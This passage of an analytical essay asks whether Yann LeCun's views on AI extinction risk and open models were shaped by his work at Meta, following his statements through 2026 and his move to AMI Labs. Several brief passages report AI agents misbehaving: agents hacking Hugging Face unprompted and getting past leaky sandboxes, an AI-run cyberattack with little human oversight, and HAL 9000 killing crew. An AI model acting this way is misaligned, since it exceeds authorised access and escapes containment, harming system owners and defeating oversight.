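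However, the paper is about research code, and someone can want scientists to share code without wanting a company to release a model that might help people make weapons. If his memory is right, LeCun also favored releasing models despite fears of misuse by 2019, four years before Meta released Llama. OpenAI was then withholding GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with disinformation. LeCun told Swisher that he "made fun of them" because the model was not capable enough to justify the alarm.

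By then he also held his views on existential risk. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. The essay made the argument about evolution and the urge to dominate that he repeated in 2023 and 2024.

That year he also discussed HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts because it expects them to interfere with its mission. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called this an example of "value misalignment", in which a machine that has a goal but no constraints, such as a ban on killing people, may do "damaging things" to reach it. So LeCun accepted a danger that people who fear AI often describe, but thought engineers could deal with it by adding constraints. He still thought so in 2023, when he told TIME that designers could hard-wire such guardrails and that choosing them would be somewhat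 like writing laws. A year later he told Swisher that people can choose to break the law but a machine built this way could not.

These dates rule out the simplest form of the accusation, that LeCun adopted his opinions to protect Llama, but working at Facebook may still have influenced them. By 2019 he had been there for about six years, and a company that invests heavily in AI has some reason to want the public to be calm about it, whether or not it gives its models away. Ruling out that influence would require a clear statement from before 2013 of his views on extinction, and his paper on software cannot substitute for one.

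Early statements are also weak evidence of why someone keeps a belief. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried as language models improved, and LeCun did not. He could have formed his opinion honestly in 2019 and still have engaged in motivated reasoning later, if having Llama to defend made it easier for him than for them to dismiss the new evidence.

LeCun had another explanation for his split with Hinton and Bengio. He told TIME that Hinton thought language models were smarter, and closer to human-level AI, than he did. He told Swisher that Bengio worried more about bad people using AI than about AI taking over. If LeCun stayed calm because he thought little of language models, his calm came partly from the opinion that Meta liked least. That is the best evidence that his pay did not shape his views. It is not conclusive, because he also told Swisher that machines would one day be smarter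 than people, and he meant his argument about the urge to dominate to cover those machines too.

### The same accusation against his rivals

In late October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, Tegmark came closer to the charge than he had around the Toronto debate. He posted that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying", and that they were attempting regulatory capture. He did not discuss Meta's lobbying. Two days later, he wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". DailyAI reproduced the exchange and the later post.

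LeCun accused his competitors of "lying," which is a more serious charge than a conflict of interest or motivated reasoning. It is the harshest version of the charge he faced himself. He offered no evidence that the three men privately thought AI was safe. In the post, he also gave Meta credit for the match between its business and his opinions that his critics found suspicious.

In an interview with CNBC, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said he was concerned about immediate harms such as misinformation and bias, the misuse of AI by criminals and other bad actors, and the difficulty of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted to discuss regulation well before "the eve of some of these dangerous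 things happening". Much like LeCun's usual answers about Meta, this was a denial followed by a restatement of his case, and it could not reassure anyone who already doubted Hassabis's motives.

Hinton had a stronger reply, which he addressed to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team. Ng had said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat". He was still voicing that fear after leaving a company that supposedly profited from it. LeCun told him that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, but did not accuse him of insincerity.

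LeCun's answer is coherent, because a company can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. But he changes the subject from whether Hinton is right to who benefits if people believe him. Hinton could make the same argument about LeCun, whose sincere reassurance was useful to Meta.

LeCun repeated the accusation in November 2025, shortly before he left Meta. Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack, saying AI did most of the work with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation in response. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

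By May 2026 he had extended the point from regulation to sales. "Don't listen to CEOs", he advised in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He recommended asking economists about jobs instead. Axios noted that LeCun was by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is trying to overcome the limits he sees in those products. That role gives him a vested interest in people believing the limits are real.

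In all these cases, LeCun reasons that the public should distrust a company's leaders when they say something the company gains from having people believe. The argument against LeCun is the same, with Meta in place of OpenAI and safety in place of danger. A chief executive may have more at stake than a chief scientist, which would justify distrusting Altman somewhat more, but LeCun would still not deserve complete trust, particularly after he told TIME that his job coloured his opinion.

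A consistent reader can either discount the views of everyone whose company has a stake or set motives aside and judge each person's arguments. The first approach excludes Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on one side and LeCun's 2023 views on the other. It weakens LeCun's position more than those of the two researchers who shared his Turing Award, because Bengio was a university professor and Hinton had left his job at Google. Bengio and Hinton could still be wrong, but LeCun would have to show that through his arguments about how machines will behave.

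## Did his views change when Meta closed its models and he left?

For most of LeCun's time at Meta, his opinions matched the company's interest, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. That changed in mid-2025, when Meta began backing away from openness while still paying him. From January 2026, Meta no longer employed him.

If LeCun's job had shaped his views, he should have adopted Meta's new caution about openness in late 2025, or at least kept quiet about it, and his views on both openness and extinction risk should have softened after he left. If Meta had simply hired someone who already agreed with it, only the company's position should have changed. If he had shaped Meta's policy of openness, that policy should have weakened as he lost influence.

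These months test his views on openness better than his views on extinction. Meta cited safety when it became more selective about releasing models, but it never had a reason to want the public to fear AI, so the only test of his views on extinction is whether they changed after he left.

### How he left

When Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its new superintelligence division in June 2025, Wang also became LeCun's manager. LeCun had previously reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). Meta also set up TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama teams, which drew FAIR into short-term work. French Tech Journal reported from LeCun's VivaTech appearance that there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. Such restrictions would have gone against one of the conditions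 on which he joined in 2013.

On November 19 he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). At first he explained the move in friendly terms. Kantouar (2025), in *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI*, quoted him as saying that Zuckerberg "really likes" his project but that its uses went far beyond Meta's core interests. He told Heikkilä more bluntly that staying had become politically difficult and that the people Meta had hired to build superintelligence were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that large language models (LLMs) would get them there.

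LeCun didn't say that he left because Meta was closing its models. The talk of restricting publications comes closest to such a reason, but it concerned research papers, and Meta released its first closed Muse model months after he left. So his departure isn't evidence that he gave up a job for open weights.

### What he said about Meta's turn

In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg announced the superintelligence division in a memo that did not mention open source. LeCun kept promoting openness, Quartz reported, and reposted praise for the "open release of Llama that changed the field". When people on X pressed him about the new division, he replied that superintelligence had "always made sense as an aspiration and long-term goal". He did not adopt Meta's new caution about openness, but he did not criticize it either, and praising an old release let him disagree with his employer safely.

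LeCun said surprisingly little about Meta's move to closed models after he left, though he was free to say more. In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he called the growing secrecy of American AI companies a strategic mistake. He said that OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed and that Anthropic had always been closed, but about Meta he said only that we would see. By June Meta had released a closed model, and the journalist Steven Levy remarked at VivaTech that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for open source. LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch," a pun on the programming tools Meta had given away years earlier.

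Leaving made LeCun more willing to criticize Meta's decisions and staff. He told Heikkilä that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests, and he called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He told MIT Technology Review that closing FAIR's robotics group was another strategic mistake. But he was already critical of language models while Meta employed him. In 2024 he said that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to the Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*.

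A charitable explanation for his mildness about Meta's closed models is that he objects far more to banning open models than to a company keeping its own closed. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", which Meta was not doing. But in January he had treated secrecy itself as a mistake, and he passed judgment on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on Meta. He also hoped to do business with Meta, which may have made him more tactful.

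Meta's commitment to open models weakened as LeCun lost influence, as would be expected if he had shaped the policy. But Llama 4's failure and Meta's wish to charge for access would explain the change just as well. Meta also released open weights again in August 2026, after he had left, so it had reasons for openness that did not depend on him.

### Openness without Meta

In June 2026 LeCun gave a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He made much the same case for a variety of AI assistants as he had made to TIME in January 2024, when he still worked for Meta, though he now warned of control by Chinese companies as well as American ones. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, nonetheless took the speech as a break with LeCun's past, adding, "Take that,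 Zuckerberg!"

LeCun had changed how he wanted to bring openness about. After leaving Meta, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, started Project Tapestry, a plan for many institutions to train one model together. Each participant keeps its own data, such as a country's digitized books, and trains the model on its own computers. It shares only the resulting parameters, which the project combines into a common model. Anyone can adapt that model to a particular language or purpose.

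LeCun's plan for openness at Meta had relied on a rich company choosing to give its work away, but Tapestry would not depend on any one company's goodwill. He told the UN that he had been promoting the idea for almost three years and had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role, "but that didn't quite fly". If he remembers this correctly, he wanted something more open than Meta did even when the two seemed to agree, and his influence at the company had limits.

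Tapestry is still mostly a plan. LeCun said such a collaboration could outperform proprietary models, but that getting everybody to work together was a problem. By June, groups from about a dozen countries and regions had joined, along with companies including IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The chipmakers profit when more institutions train models, so they have their own reason to help.

His position on misuse has hardened. In 2024 he played down the help that the models then available gave to someone planning a bioweapon, but he did not extend this to future models. In 2026, when models were much more capable, he told the UN without that qualification that the dangers of bioweapons and cyberattacks were "very widely overstated". He compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

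LeCun's comparison of AI to the printing press works only if AI mainly spreads knowledge, which is how he described language models at VivaTech. But AI agents can also carry out tasks, which a printing press cannot do. LeCun also told the UN that in coding and mathematics these systems can "invent new things a little bit". That was a concession, because he had said that they cannot reason. It also undermines his comparison, because cyberattacks require coding.

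### "Zero concerns"

The following month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without anyone directing them to. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed-off computer systems meant to contain them.

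This agrees with what he said about HAL 9000 in 2019, that engineers need to give such machines constraints. But it weakens his comparison of AI with jet engines, which relied on engineers to make AI safe. In 2025 he was still saying that major harm was extremely unlikely if engineers designed the systems properly, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Now he was telling Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. If so, the people he was relying on are not doing the job properly.

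He could reply that early jet engines failed too, and engineers learned from the failures. He also still thinks human-level AI is more than two or three years away, which would leave time to learn. His position is coherent, but it justifies some concern about how companies behave in the meantime, and he expressed none.

His account of his opponents' motives changed as well. In 2023 he had implied that the heads of rival companies were lying about existential risk to win favourable regulation. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. LeCun blamed effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good that counts AI risk among its main causes. He also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which would make profit an unlikely motive for them.

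On November 22 LeCun again suspected a strategy, and in a post on X he accused Amodei of having always exaggerated the dangers in order to get open models "made illegal" and keep control himself. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. LeCun did not explain how this accusation fit with his other one, though a person can be both sincere and eager for control.

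Amodei had not publicly answered the post when Faisal wrote, but in July he had written that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The company wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. LeCun was wrong to call this a ban, but his worry is reasonable. Amodei praised only open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and a strict test could block the release of the most capable ones. Anthropic also gains when businesses pay for its models instead of downloading free ones.

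### AMI Labs and its interests

Meta no longer pays LeCun, but the success of his new company, AMI Labs, depends on some of his opinions. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta’s ex AI boss* that it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. The company is building "world models", systems that learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves, so that they can plan actions in it. Its central bet is that language models cannot become truly intelligent.

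LeCun was already calling language models an "off-ramp" in 2023, before he made the bet, so the bet did not create the belief. But it will make the belief harder to give up, because he would have to tell his investors he had been wrong. He has also made the belief harder to refute. In January he told MIT Technology Review that the latest systems are no longer pure language models but combine them with other software. If such a system did something he had said language models could not do, he could credit the other software.

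This matters to the debate about extinction risk because LeCun has often reassured people by pointing to the limits of today's AI. If AMI succeeds, it will remove those limits, and he will have to rely on his other argument, that engineers can build in reliable constraints. AMI would then also need the public to believe that argument.

His case for openness also helps AMI, though less directly. He told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments wanted a credible AI company that was neither American nor Chinese, and that this would help AMI. At the UN he urged countries to seek independence from American and Chinese AI, and ended by describing the coming revolution that his company depends on. Tapestry is a separate project, and nothing suggests that AMI would own the model.

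AMI has promised to publish its findings and release much of its code as open source, according to the trade publication VKTR, which warned that the promise "will be tested". The promise resembles what LeCun asked of Facebook in 2013, and neither agreement commits the company to releasing the weights of its most valuable models. LeCun said that investors like open source because many start-ups depend on it. But they may feel differently, as Meta did, about giving away a model that AMI could sell.

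AMI also has ties to Meta. LeCun described Meta as a partner interested in some of the research, though not an investor, and said it could become AMI's first customer. AMI's chief operating officer, Laurent Solly, used to run Meta's European business. There seems to be no public record of whether LeCun still owns Meta shares. If he does, he still has a financial stake in its success, although Meta's interest in openness is more mixed than it was in 2023.

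### What his consistency can prove

LeCun has kept both of his main views since leaving Meta, but he had spent years ridiculing people who feared extinction, so changing his mind would have been embarrassing no matter who paid him. People can also keep a belief that a job helped form after they leave the job, because by then they have arguments for it and friends who share it.

LeCun's consistency is therefore stronger evidence against the charge that he was insincere than against the charge that his job swayed his views. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone whose views owe nothing to his job has a 95% chance of keeping them after he leaves. The chance might be 80% for someone whose job swayed him and who has defended the resulting views for years, and 20% for someone who only said what his employer wanted. On these figures, LeCun would be almost five times as likely to keep his views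 if they were independent of his job as if he were insincere, but only about 1.2 times as likely as if his job had swayed him.

The 20% may be too low for LeCun, because AMI gives him new reasons to say some of the same things. But those reasons are weakest for open weights, which AMI has not promised to release. LeCun also kept defending open weights while Meta was turning away from them.
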